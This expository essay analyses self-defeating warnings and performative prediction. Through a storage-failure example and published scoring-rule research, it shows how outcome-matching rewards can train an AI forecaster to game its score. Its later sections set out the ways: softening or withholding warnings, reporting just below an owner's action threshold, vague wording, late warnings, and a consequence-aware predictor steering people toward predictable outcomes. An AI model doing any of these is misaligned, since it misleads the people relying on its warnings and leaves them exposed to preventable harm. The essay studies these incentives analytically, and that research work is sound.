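# Self-defeating warnings and rewards for accurate prediction

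## Warnings that prevent what they predict

A self-defeating warning is one that leads people to act in ways that make the predicted harm less likely. Suppose an AI assistant that looks after a small firm's computers tells the owner that the storage system will fail within a week, and puts the risk at 80% if she does nothing. She pays for a repair, which lowers the risk to 5%, and the system doesn't fail that week. The prediction is then logged as wrong because no failure occurred.

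The mark does little harm until somebody attaches a reward to it. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them, which means scoring what a system does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. An outcome-matching reward is higher the closer a prediction or piece of advice comes to what then happened. This is a sensible way to reward most forecasts, but the storage assistant would have scored better if the owner had ignored its warning and lost her data. It might also have scored better by softening the warning or keeping quiet.

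In this example, the risk of failure is a = 0.8 without action and b = 0.05 after the repair. A failure costs the firm 100, in arbitrary units. The repair costs 25 in one version of the example and 65 in the other.

| | Repair costs 25 | Repair costs 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of doing nothing | 80 | 80 |
| Expected cost of repairing (repair plus remaining risk) | 25 + 5 = 30 | 65 + 5 = 70 |
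| Expected saving from the repair | 50 | 10 |
| Action threshold t | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The action threshold t is the lowest reported risk at which the owner takes the precaution. The values in the table assume that she reads the assistant's figure as the risk if she does nothing and cares only about expected cost. She therefore repairs if 100 times that figure is at least the price of the repair plus the 5 she still expects to lose afterward. At a true risk of 0.8, repairing is the better choice in both versions, but only narrowly with the more expensive repair.

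If a hundred firms in the same position all make the repair, about 5 have a failure, whereas about 80 would have had one without it. Provided the repair never causes a failure itself, about 75 firms avoided one because of the warning, and another 20 would have been fine anyway. The 75 are cases of averted harm, meaning harm that the warning prevented. In the log, all 95 quiet weeks look the same. Telling them apart would require knowing the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if the assistant had given no warning or the owner had left the system alone. Nobody can observe that outcome for a firm that made the repair.

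A quiet week after a warning is poor evidence for or against the warning, so the assistant doesn't deserve credit for every quiet week. A second assistant might warn a hundred firms with healthy storage that failure is imminent. If they all repaired, almost nothing would fail, and its log would look much like the good assistant's, but the firms would have spent 25 or 65 each on unnecessary repairs.

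### Scoring a forecast that changes nothing

The standard tool for grading probabilities is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their honest probabilities, provided the forecast does not affect the event. A common example is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

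Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8. If she says 0.8, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 when it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 when it stays dry. Her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Hedging at 0.5 would give her 0.25 whatever the weather. Bluffing at 1 would give her a perfect 0 on wet days and a 1 on dry ones, for an expected 0.20. In general, if the true probability is p and she reports r, her expected score is

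p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term comes from the weather, and she can't change it. The second is the penalty for reporting something other than p, and it is zero only when r equals p. So she does best by reporting p, even if she doesn't care about being honest.

All of this assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) that most work on scoring rules takes this for granted. They quote a 1956 paper in which McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The principal is whoever pays for the forecast. The probability of rain, p, stays at 0.8 whatever the forecaster reports, but the probability that the storage system fails depends on what the assistant reports, because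 the owner can act on the report.

Boeken and colleagues call such forecasts performative predictions, meaning predictions that change the probability of the event they are about. Their example of a self-defeating one is a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policy makers to impose social distancing or start vaccinating, which prevents many of the cases. Their formal definition of a self-defeating prediction covers any forecast that differs, in either direction, from the distribution of outcomes it causes. Self-defeating warnings are a narrower category, in which the forecast and the outcomes differ because people have made a harm less likely.

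### Prophets and economists

John Venn remarked in 1866 that publishing general observations about human conduct may influence that conduct. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, suggest that he was perhaps the first influential scholar to comment on this effect.

The better-known source is the sociologist Robert K. Merton. Merton (1948), *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, opens with a parable in which a sound bank collapses because a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. A self-defeating warning has the opposite effect, since it leads people to prevent what it predicts. King and Mertens observe that self-fulfilling forecasts produce no error signal. A successful warning does produce one, even though the forecaster made no error.

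Merton discussed self-defeating predictions in a single footnote. He called this type the "suicidal prophecy", which changes what people do so much that it "fails to be borne out", and said that it was important but not his subject. He also thought that only in human affairs do predictions affect their own outcome. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, he wrote, does not influence its orbit. The disks in the storage system are physical objects too, but a forecast can affect whether one fails, because a person with a repair budget can get to it first.

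Another puzzle is whether a public forecast can ever be right if people keep reacting to it. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) describes the regress that had led people to doubt this, and cites a 1928 book by the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The forecaster corrects the forecast to allow for the public's reaction, but the public then reacts to the corrected forecast and falsifies that too, and so on without end. The storage assistant can get caught in the same loop. If it gives the risk as 0.8, the owner makes the repair, and 0.8 is now far too high. If it foresees this and says 0.05 instead, the owner sees no reason to repair, so the risk stays at 0.8 and 0.05 is far too low.

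In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani considered the market for an ordinary commodity, where a published price forecast changes what suppliers expect and so changes the price. Herbert Simon studied election polls in the same year. All three concluded that a public forecast can still be correct after people have reacted to it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. According to Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), they relied on the same theorem from topology, which applies if the quantities stay within bounds and respond to one another without jumps. For example, a forecast of a total traffic jam sends drivers to other roads, and a forecast of empty lanes draws them in. If drivers respond by degrees, some forecast in between should lead to about as much traffic as it predicted. The owner of the storage system either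 repairs it or does not, so the reaction comes in one jump and the theorem does not guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera stresses that in the 1954 model this requires knowing the whole system of reactions, including how far people believe the forecast, since each degree of belief has its own correct figure. Palacio-Vera's own model, in which people revise their expectations after each error, requires the forecaster to know less in situations like traffic, where many people do the opposite of what they expect others to do. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

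The economists wanted to know whether a public forecast could come true, but a person who warns of a failing storage system hopes the forecast won't. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, a book on the ethics of technology, that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it "the height of injustice" to deride the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, which quotes the passage, compares Jonas with his biblical namesake, Jonah, whose warnings moved an entire city to repent and so saved it. Jonah first ran away from the errand, and he was angry when the city survived, saying that he had fled because he expected God to relent. On one reading, he is an early case of an adviser who would rather stay silent than see his forecast fail.

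Jonas's defence of the alarmist holds when the danger was real and people acted on the warning, but an alarmist who was mistaken can offer the same defence. The assistant that frightened a hundred firms with healthy disks could say that it meant its warning to prevent failures. People also wrongly dismiss good warnings by taking a precaution's success as a sign that the danger was small, which is often called the preparedness paradox. Being fair to the person who warned therefore requires some evidence about what would have happened without the warning.

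### When the problem arises

Most forecasts never run into any of this. The trouble needs three conditions at once:

1. The recipient sees the warning in time.
2. The recipient can reduce the risk.
3. The score uses the outcome that actually occurred.

People who hear a rain forecast can't change whether it rains. A farmer can bring in the hay, but the rain falls regardless, so the forecaster's Brier score still measures the accuracy of the forecasts. But people can sometimes prevent the harm a warning predicts. Suppose an agency predicts that a flood will kill people in a certain valley. The residents believe the prediction and leave before the flood comes, so nobody dies and the prediction turns out to be wrong.

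If the same agency had also predicted how high the river would rise, the evacuation would not have affected the accuracy of that forecast, because moving people does not change the water level. The farmer's case also depends on which event is scored, since the farmer can act on a forecast that the hay will get wet and keep it dry. To tell whether a forecast can defeat itself, one has to ask whether anyone who hears it can change the exact event being scored, because knowing whether the hazard is natural or man-made is not enough.

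Timing matters just as much. If the owner opens the assistant's message only after the week is over, the prediction had no influence and can be scored fairly from the log. Some forecasters deliberately arrange something similar. Boeken and colleagues mention a Covid-19 forecasting project by Bracher and others that kept to short horizons, over which new public health measures would hardly affect the numbers. Short horizons keep the scoring fair but make the forecasts less useful for preventing the cases they predict. Hospitals could still use them to plan beds, whereas the storage firm has no other use for a warning that comes too late for the repair.

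Recipients may also see a warning and not act on it. King and Mertens point out that a prediction has no effect until somebody treats it as credible, and that people do so for many reasons besides the evidence, including the predictor's reputation, deference, or a procedure that requires them to use the prediction. The heeding rate, h, is the share of recipients who act when warned. When h is zero, a storage warning is as safe to score as a rain forecast, because the warning doesn't change the outcome. As recipients come to trust the assistant more, h rises, and so does the share of accurate warnings that prevent the problem they predict and therefore receive a bad score.

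A designer could avoid the problem by making warnings late or limiting them to harms that nobody can prevent, but the assistant would then be of little use. The designer can still change how the assistant is scored. It would be fair to compare the assistant's 0.8 with what would have happened without the repair. But the firm made the repair that week, so nobody observed that outcome, and the log compares the 0.8 with a zero.

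## Why an accurate warning scores badly once it is heeded

How much an accurate warning lowers the score depends on how the developer computes the score and how the owner reacts to the report. Three calculations show this, using the storage example and school algebra. None of them comes from a published paper. In each one, the assistant knows the risk without action (a), the risk with action (b) and how owners react, and it gives whichever report has the best expected score. The calculations show only which reports those are. Real systems may fall well short of the assistant described here, and what they learn depends on how developers train them.

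### Marking warnings right or wrong

The simplest outcome-matching reward gives the assistant one point if its prediction matches what happened and nothing otherwise. The assistant either warns that the storage system will fail or keeps quiet, and the developer counts silence as a prediction that it won't fail.

Suppose every owner heeds the warning. The system then fails with probability b, so the warning earns its point 5% of the time. If the assistant keeps quiet, the owner does nothing and the system survives with probability 1 − a, which is 20%. Silence is four times as likely to earn the point. In general, silence wins whenever b is smaller than 1 − a, or in other words whenever

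a + b < 1.

Across a hundred firms, an assistant that gives no warnings scores about 20 points, while one that warns all hundred scores about 5 and gets no points for the 75 failures it prevented.

Some owners won't listen, of course. With a heeding rate of h, a share h of the owners face the lower risk b and the rest still face a, so a warning matches the outcome with probability

(1 − h)a + hb = a − h(a − b).

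In the storage example, the probability that a warning is right is 0.8 − 0.75h, where h is the share of owners who heed it. Warnings are right 80% of the time if nobody listens, 42.5% if half the owners listen, and 20% if 80% listen, which is the same as for staying silent. Once more than 80% of owners trust the assistant enough to listen, it scores higher by staying silent.

Better remedies have a similar effect. If a new kind of repair cut the remaining risk from 5% to 1%, a fully heeded warning would match the outcome only 1% of the time, and silence would start to score higher than warning at a heeding rate of about 76% instead of 80%. A poor repair that left a 30% risk would make a + b equal to 1.1, so warning would score higher than silence even if every owner listened. Under this reward, warnings score highest when people ignore them or can't do much about the danger.

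Right-or-wrong marking has another fault, unrelated to self-defeating warnings. If the risk of failure is 40%, the system will probably survive, so "no failure" is more likely to be marked right even when nobody reads the prediction. Yet a 40% risk justifies a repair that costs 25, because the expected cost is 40 without the repair and 30 with it. A developer who noticed this might blame the whole problem on the crude marking and switch to probabilities and a proper scoring rule. That would fix this fault but not the one caused by self-defeating warnings.

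### Scoring a probability against an action threshold

The first term of the expected Brier score, p(1 − p) + (r − p)², measures how hard the event is to predict. It is largest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. Boeken and colleagues call this term the entropy, and they call the second term, the penalty for misreporting, the divergence. Unlike a rain forecaster, the storage assistant can reduce either term, because its report affects p. It can reduce the divergence by matching the risk more closely, or the entropy by steering the owner into a situation where the outcome is easier to predict.

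Take an owner who repairs if the report is at least her action threshold t, where t lies between b and a. If the report is below t, she does nothing and the risk is a, so the assistant scores best by getting as close to a as it can without triggering the repair. That means reporting just below t. If the report is t or higher, she repairs and the risk is b, so the assistant scores best with the lowest figure in that range, which is t itself. The expected scores of these two candidates are:

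- just below t: a(1 − a) + (a − t)² = a − 2at + t²
- at t: b(1 − b) + (t − b)² = b − 2bt + t²

Lower is better, and the first exceeds the second by

(a − b)(1 − 2t).

So the assistant scores better by triggering the repair when t is below one half and by preventing it when t is above one half. Here are the expected Brier scores for both versions of the storage example.

| Report | Repair costs 65 (t = 0.70) | Repair costs 25 (t = 0.30) |
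|---|---|---|
| 0 (no repair) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Just below the threshold (no repair) | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| At the threshold (repair) | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 (repair) | 0.61 | 0.61 |

With the expensive repair, an assistant that reports whole percentages says 69%, so the owner does nothing and misses an expected saving of 10. With the cheap repair, it says 30%, the mildest warning that gets her to act. She makes the repair and is better off by 50 on average, so the scoring doesn't harm her, but the assistant has told her that the decision is close when it isn't. In both versions, saying 80% would score worse than these reports, and staying silent, which counts as a report of 0, would score worse still.

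The dividing line is at one half because the Brier score is better when the outcome is the one closer to the reported probability. An assistant that has reported about 0.7 scores 0.09 if the system fails and 0.49 if it doesn't, so it gains from a failure. An assistant that has reported about 0.3 gains by the same amount if the system doesn't fail. The repair changes the probability of failure by 0.75, and the scores for the two outcomes differ by 0.40, so the middle rows of the table differ by 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30.

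In this example, a threshold of one half corresponds to a repair price of 45, and the repair is worth making at any price up to 75. Between those prices, the owner should repair, but the assistant scores better if she doesn't. Skipping the repair in that range costs her at most 30 on average.

### Which risk the number describes

The report of 0.80 scores badly because it gives the risk if the owner does nothing, while the Brier score compares it with what happens after she reacts.

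There is no fixed point to report instead. Any report below her threshold is too low, because the risk stays at 0.8, and any report at or above it is too high, because the repair lowers the risk to 0.05. This holds whether the repair costs 25 or 65.

A fixed point can return if some owners ignore the warning. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and only half of the owners ever act on a report. If the report is above 0.3, 42.5% of the firms fail, so a report of 0.425 is correct. It also has the best expected Brier score (0.24, against 0.41 for a report just below the threshold). This forecast is accurate for the firms as a group, but an owner deciding whether to act needs to know her risk if she does nothing. If she takes 42.5% to be that risk, she will underestimate it by about half.

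### When people react by degrees

So far the assistant has known the owner's threshold exactly, so the risk drops suddenly once the reported risk reaches it. If the assistant doesn't know the threshold, it has to average over the possible values, and the average risk falls gradually as the reported risk rises. The same happens if it sends one forecast to many firms with different thresholds. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, another 1% of owners repair for each extra percentage point of reported risk, and the average risk after a report of r is 0.8 − 0.75r.

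Write this more generally as

f(r) = a − kr,

where k measures how strongly people react. The fixed point is the report for which r = a − kr, so it equals a/(1 + k). Putting f(r) in place of p, the expected Brier score comes to

a − (k + 2a)r + (1 + 2k)r²,

and this is lowest at

r = (k + 2a) / (2(2k + 1)).

For the storage firms, with a = 0.8 and k = 0.75, the best report is 0.47 and the fixed point is 0.457. These are close to each other but far below 0.8. An owner with a threshold of 0.7 who reads 47% won't repair, even though she should.

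Two milder cases, both with k = 0.3, show the direction of the error more clearly. In one, a precaution can lower the risk from 0.9 to 0.6, and in the other, from 0.4 to 0.1.

| | a = 0.9 | a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 0.692 | 0.308 |
| Best-scoring report | 0.656 | 0.344 |
| Risk after the best-scoring report | 0.703 | 0.297 |

In the high-risk case, the assistant softens its warning relative to the fixed point, so slightly fewer people take precautions and the harm becomes slightly more likely. In the low-risk case, it exaggerates, so more people take precautions and the harm becomes less likely. (Even the exaggerated figure is below 0.4, the risk a person faces if she does nothing.) Both distortions move the actual risk away from one half, where the outcome is hardest to predict. This kind of score therefore favours predictable outcomes, which means understating a danger that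 will probably materialise anyway and can mean exaggerating a smaller one.

The gap between the best report and the fixed point is k(½ − r\*)/(1 + 2k), where r\* is the fixed point. It disappears only if people don't react at all or if the fixed point is exactly one half. The reward for misreporting is also small in both of the milder cases, where the best report scores 0.211 and the fixed point 0.213, a difference of about 1%. A score that changes so little near its best point may not move a real system very far. A sharp threshold that the system can detect is more worrying. With the owner whose threshold was 0.7, the assistant scored 0.17 for staying below it and 0.61 for reporting the true figure.

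*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) found the same pattern with a curved reaction. Chan's "reversion" model assumes that confident forecasts in either direction pull the probability back toward one half, as when an election forecast makes victory look certain and the favourite's supporters stay at home. Under three common proper scoring rules, the best-scoring forecast understates probabilities above one half and overstates those below it. If the original probability is 0.8, Chan's formula puts the best report under the Brier score at about 0.68. When Chan instead assumed that the probability drifts toward the forecast, the errors were in the opposite direction.

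Chan's model counts a report as honest if it gives the probability before anyone reacts, which is closer to what the storage owner wants to know than a fixed point is. Chan added an audit to the model, with an expected fine that grows as the report moves away from that probability. For every proper scoring rule and any size of fine, the honest report still did not maximize the expected reward, except where the probability was 0, 0.5 or 1. Larger fines brought the report with the highest expected reward closer to the honest one. Flat pay combined with an audit removed the incentive to misreport, but the audit has to detect departures from a probability that nobody observes, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

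### Can a better scoring rule fix it?

The Brier score is one of infinitely many proper scoring rules, and another might behave better. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They had in mind "oracle AI", a proposed type of system that makes predictions and does not pursue goals of its own. Their forecaster, human or machine, knows how the probabilities will respond to each possible forecast and chooses the forecast with the best expected score. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, so an honest forecast is a fixed point.

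A scoring rule is strictly proper if the honest report is the only best one when forecasts change nothing. Their first result is that, for any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, the world can react to forecasts in a way that makes this probability the only fixed point but lets some other report score better.

The proof starts from an imaginary world in which an event's probability always equals the forecast. Every report is then honest, but reports near 0 or 1 score better because near-certain events are easier to predict. A slight change in the reaction to forecasts can leave only one honest report. For example, if a report of r leads to a probability of 0.95r + 0.03, the only fixed point is 0.6. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. Reporting 1 leads to a probability of 0.98 and an expected score of 0.02. The second report is slightly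 too high, but it scores better because it makes the event much more predictable.

That proof uses a self-fulfilling reaction, in which higher forecasts lead to higher probabilities, so it doesn't by itself cover a warning that people heed. A second theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues is broader. For a reaction drawn at random from a wide family of smooth reactions, the best-scoring report is almost surely not a fixed point, leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1. Similarly, the gap in the formula above is zero only when the fixed point is exactly one half.

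Even a forecaster who had to be honest would have a choice if there were several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers decide whether to withdraw their money based partly on the prediction. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all turn out to be correct, with expected Brier scores of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster should avoid 60%, but it would score no better by choosing 10%, under which the bank probably survives, than by choosing 90%.

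For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derive means that the best-scoring report r differs from the probability it brings about by at most L × |r − ½|, where L is the steepest slope of the reaction. A reaction with a slope of 0.3 can therefore produce an error of at most 15 percentage points, and less if the report is near one half. In the case above with a = 0.9, the report of 0.656 leads to a risk of 0.703. The error of 0.047 equals the bound, 0.3 × 0.156, so the bound can be exact for self-defeating reactions too. The bound does not limit the error for the owner with a sharp threshold, because her reaction has no steepest slope.

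Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with the Brier score, using linear reactions to the forecast. For yes-or-no events, they found some fairly large errors even where the forecast had little influence. For events with five possible outcomes, they generated 1,000 random reactions and dropped 52 runs that took too long to finish. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported probabilities and the resulting ones, was 0.10, and the middle half of the runs had errors between 0.042 and 0.138. They describe errors greater than 5–10% as common in their toy setting.

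Those figures need some care when applied to warnings. The yes-or-no simulations used slopes from 0 to 1, so a higher forecast never made the event less likely. For simplicity, they left out negative slopes, which describe self-defeating warnings. The formula for f(r) = a − kr fills part of this gap. With k = 0.3, it gives errors of similar size, about 5 percentage points in both of the cases in the table. None of this work measured how real owners or patients respond to each extra point of reported risk in order to put a realistic k into these models.

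For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a designer who knows a limit on how steeply the event's probability changes with the report can build a proper scoring rule that brings the best report as close as desired to the probability it leads to. However, such a rule must penalize a small misreport near one probability vastly more than the same misreport near another, as if a human forecaster stood to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI system trained on it might predict poorly wherever the stakes were low. They also prove that every scoring rule with this guarantee has the same drawback, and that with three or more outcomes no proper scoring rule can achieve arbitrarily good accuracy.

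Even a perfect version of this rule would only produce a fixed point, which is a forecast that remains accurate after the owner responds to it. No such forecast exists for the owner with a sharp threshold. The owner who wants to know her risk without the repair would instead learn her risk given her response to the forecast.

### Forecasts that cannot be correct

Boeken and colleagues also work out a version of their Covid-19 example in which the reaction is even starker than the storage owner's. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%, and otherwise they do nothing. Distancing guarantees few cases, and without it there are many. A forecast of 50% or less is therefore followed by many cases, and a forecast above 50% by few, so no probability is correct. Boeken and colleagues mention that people sometimes call this the prophet's dilemma.

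In the notation of the storage example, a = 1, b = 0 and t = 0.5, so the formula (a − b)(1 − 2t) equals zero. A forecaster who says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and there is an epidemic, while one who says 51% gets 0.26 and there isn't. The scores differ by only about 0.01, though the difference between the two forecasts would matter enormously to the public.

One possible solution is a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each action. In the Covid-19 example, "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the policy makers do. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules still don't always give the correct forecast the best score, even if the forecast influences the outcome only through the action taken.

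The proof uses a self-defeating prophecy. Suppose a decision maker chooses between two actions, one with an outcome that is easy to predict and one with an outcome that is hard to predict. The decision maker picks the more predictable action only after seeing one particular incorrect forecast. A forecaster who reports correctly is therefore scored on the outcome that is hard to predict. One who gives that incorrect forecast loses points for the error but is scored on the easier outcome, and scores higher overall if the error is small enough.

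In one of their examples, an event has a probability of 0.5 under the first action and 0.25 under the second. The decision maker takes the second action only if the forecast for the first is at most 0.4 and the forecast for the second is at least 0.4. Correct forecasts lead to the first action and an expected Brier score of 0.25. Reporting 0.4 for both leads to the second action and a score of 0.21, which is better because lower Brier scores are better, even though both forecasts are wrong. If the decision maker chooses at random a third of the time, the difference narrows to about 0.24 against 0.22.

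This result shows what can happen under some way of making decisions, and the decision maker in the proof behaves rather strangely, since she takes the easy action only when the forecast is wrong in a particular way. Boeken and colleagues also show that better-behaved scores exist under further conditions, for example if the decision maker always chooses the action that looks best according to the forecast. With a single-number forecast, the accurate warning scores badly even if the owner simply repairs her storage system when the reported risk is high enough to justify the price.

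## What an agent learns when trained on such a score

In the calculations above, the assistant had information about the risks and how owners react. Training can produce similar behaviour in a system that has neither. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) uses only the scores, so neither the training algorithm nor the assistant has to detect that the owner made a repair, let alone that the warning led her to make it.

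### How training changes the rate of warning

Take the simplest reward again, one point if the prediction matches the outcome and nothing otherwise. Suppose the assistant looks after many storage systems that all carry the same risk, and that it warns each owner with probability w and otherwise keeps quiet. Its expected reward per firm is

w[a − h(a − b)] + (1 − w)(1 − a),

where the square bracket is the chance that a warning matches the outcome, and 1 − a is the chance that silence does.

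Training algorithms usually adjust the log-odds of warning, ln(w/(1 − w)), because any value of the log-odds gives a valid probability. The gradient is the rate at which the expected reward rises as the log-odds increase:

w(1 − w)(2a − 1 − h(a − b)).

Training makes warnings more common when this gradient is positive and rarer when it is negative. The factor w(1 − w) is never negative, so the sign depends on the last bracket, which is the expected reward for warning minus the expected reward for silence. For the storage firms, this difference is 0.6 − 0.75h. If an assistant warns half the time, the gradient is 0.15 when no owner listens, 0.056 when half of them do, zero when 80% do, and −0.0375 when they all do.

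An assistant that few people trust therefore learns to warn. Owners ignore its warnings, the disks fail, and the log makes the assistant look reliable. Owners who read the log start to listen. Once more than 80% of them do, the same algorithm with the same reward starts to train the assistant not to warn, although the disks are as likely to fail as before and the assistant is as good at spotting the danger. If the owners then lost faith because so many warnings seemed to be false alarms, h would fall and training would favour warnings again.

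The reversal is slow in this example. With a step size of 1 and no sampling noise, the rate of warning takes about 22 updates to rise from 50% to 90% while nobody listens. If everybody then starts to listen, it takes about 90 updates to fall back to 50%. A developer who checked the system only before people started to listen would see nothing wrong. An assistant that has come to warn every time never tries silence, so it never receives the higher reward for silence and can't learn from it.

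The problem is worse for more moderate risks. If the risk without action is 0.6 instead of 0.8, training starts to push the agent towards silence once 36% of owners listen, and the push when everybody listens is more than twice as strong as it is at 0.8.

### Several forecasts, one outcome

Developers often train language models with a group-based form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, the developer scores each one, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each. Answers that score above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained forecasters this way in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, with eight answers per question. One of their rewards is the Brier score with its sign reversed so that higher is better, −(p − y)² for a forecast p and an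 outcome y.

Suppose a developer trained the storage assistant with this reward while it was advising real firms. The assistant drafts two forecasts for one owner, 0.8 and 0.2, and she sees only the 0.8. She makes the repair and nothing fails. The 0.8 then scores −0.64 and the 0.2 scores −0.04. Their average is −0.34, so the 0.8 is 0.30 below it and the 0.2 is 0.30 above it. The algorithm therefore makes 0.2 more likely next time. But the 0.2 scored better because the owner saw the 0.8 and made the repair. If she had seen the 0.2 instead, she would have left the system alone, and it would probably have failed.

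This is an inference from the published reward formula. Nobody has reported seeing it happen, and Turtel and colleagues did not show their model's forecasts to people who could act on them.

A single outcome can mislead any forecaster. If forecasts had no influence and the system failed 80% of the time, a forecast of 0.2 would score better than one of 0.8 in one case out of five. Over many cases 0.8 would score better overall, so more data would correct the error. After a repair, however, 0.2 scores better in 95% of cases, so more data reinforces the error.

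Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove that subtracting the group average does not change the expected direction of learning under a proper scoring rule. Their proof assumes that the sampled forecasts are independent of the outcome they share, given the evidence the model has collected. This means the forecast must not affect the event, a condition the owner breaks when she acts on one of the drafts. Ye and colleagues also prove that a standard extra step, dividing each score by the spread of scores within the group, can shift the probability that the model learns to report. Both they and Turtel and colleagues left out this step to avoid distorting the incentive for honest forecasts, but leaving it out does not solve the problem of a forecast that changes the event.

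If the developer kept training the storage assistant, the algorithm would pull its forecasts down towards 0.05 for as long as owners saw high figures and made repairs, because the failure rate would then be 5%. Once the forecasts dropped below the owners' threshold, the repairs would stop, 80% of the systems would fail, and the algorithm would pull the forecasts back up. Grunberg and Modigliani's regress would therefore occur during training. With small and frequent updates, the forecasts should hover around the threshold, with just enough owners making the repair to keep the average risk there too. That means about two thirds of owners for a threshold of 0.30, and about 13% for a threshold of 0.70.

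The earlier calculation gave a different result because it scored each report only on the outcome that report led to, so the assistant gained by steering the owner towards a predictable outcome. In a group, a forecast that makes the outcome more predictable also raises the scores of similar drafts, so it scores little above their average. This removes most of the incentive to steer the owner, but the assistant still doesn't learn to report 0.8.

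### An agent that anticipates its own influence

The assistant can learn all of this without understanding that people react to its warnings. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes call a predictor "consequence-aware" if it considers the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict, and "consequence-blind" if it does not. A blind assistant can learn to stop warning only after many cases in which owners listened. An aware one could soften its first warning, because it could infer from general knowledge that worried owners make repairs. The forecaster that Oesterheld and colleagues studied was consequence-aware.

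Rubi and Johannes mainly discuss predictors trained on historical data, which contain no cases where the predictor's own output changed the outcome. A predictor that is aware of its own influence and one that is blind to it can therefore do equally well in training but behave differently once people start to read their forecasts. Rubi and Johannes think blindness would be safer but is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training procedure that makes it more likely.

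An assistant's blindness only partly protects the storage owner. It removes the motive to manipulate her, but training on heeded warnings still moves the forecast away from 0.8. A developer can stop a blind assistant from drifting by ending the training or by leaving out the cases in which owners acted. Neither step would necessarily change an aware assistant that already aims for a good score, since it can work out which reports will earn one.

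### Behaviours that earn a higher score

Several other ways of warning badly also raise the score. Each one changes a particular term in the formulas above.

| Behaviour | What it changes | Effect in the storage example |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Swaps a − h(a − b), the chance that a warning matches, for 1 − a | Right 20% of the time instead of 5%, if every owner listens |
| A probability just under the threshold | Prevents the repair, which improves the Brier score by (a − b)(2t − 1) when t is above one half | Expected Brier score of 0.17 instead of 0.47 at a threshold of 0.70 |
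| Vague wording | Lowers h, so that less is subtracted from a | Right 57.5% of the time instead of 12.5%, if h drops from 90% to 30% |
| A warning too late to act on | Raises b towards a, so that a − b shrinks | Right 80% of the time instead of 5%, if the repair no longer helps |

Whenever the risk is above one half, a warning that has no effect scores better than silence. The right-or-wrong reward therefore gives the agent an incentive to get a warning on the record without anybody acting on it, and such a warning would appear in the log as a success. People do something similar when they protect themselves from blame by placing an important warning deep in a long report.

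The late warning also does well under the Brier score, where lower is better. An honest 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16 if it arrives when nothing more can be done, and 0.61 if it arrives in time. For the owner with the threshold of 0.70, a late warning even scores slightly better than a report just under the threshold, which scores 0.17. An audit that checked only whether the assistant's probabilities were honest would miss the problem, which is the timing.

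Whether an agent learns to stay silent depends on how the developer scores a missing answer. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the best possible reward is zero, so a model that could skip questions without penalty would do best by skipping all of them. Turtel and colleagues prevent this by giving an invalid answer a reward of −1, the same as the worst possible forecast. This works when the developer asks the questions, but it is harder to apply to an assistant that monitors equipment and reports only the problems it finds, because the developer would first need a list of the problems it should have reported.

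Training can only reinforce behaviour that the system sometimes produces. A language model's wording varies between samples, so some warnings will be vaguer than others by chance, and the training algorithm can select among them. Late warnings will occur only if the assistant controls when it sends its messages. Reporting just under the threshold requires a system that gives numbers, and owners whose thresholds are similar enough for a pattern to emerge.

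### Forecasters already trained on outcomes

Researchers already use outcome-matching rewards to train language models to forecast news events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions drawn from the news. The model receives only articles published before a cutoff date and gives a probability. A separate language model then determines what happened from later articles. The reward is the log score, a proper scoring rule that uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. On 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, the training improved the average Brier score by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. A model about seven times as large from the same family scored 0.211. On 500 questions the team had generated, the improvement was about 19%.

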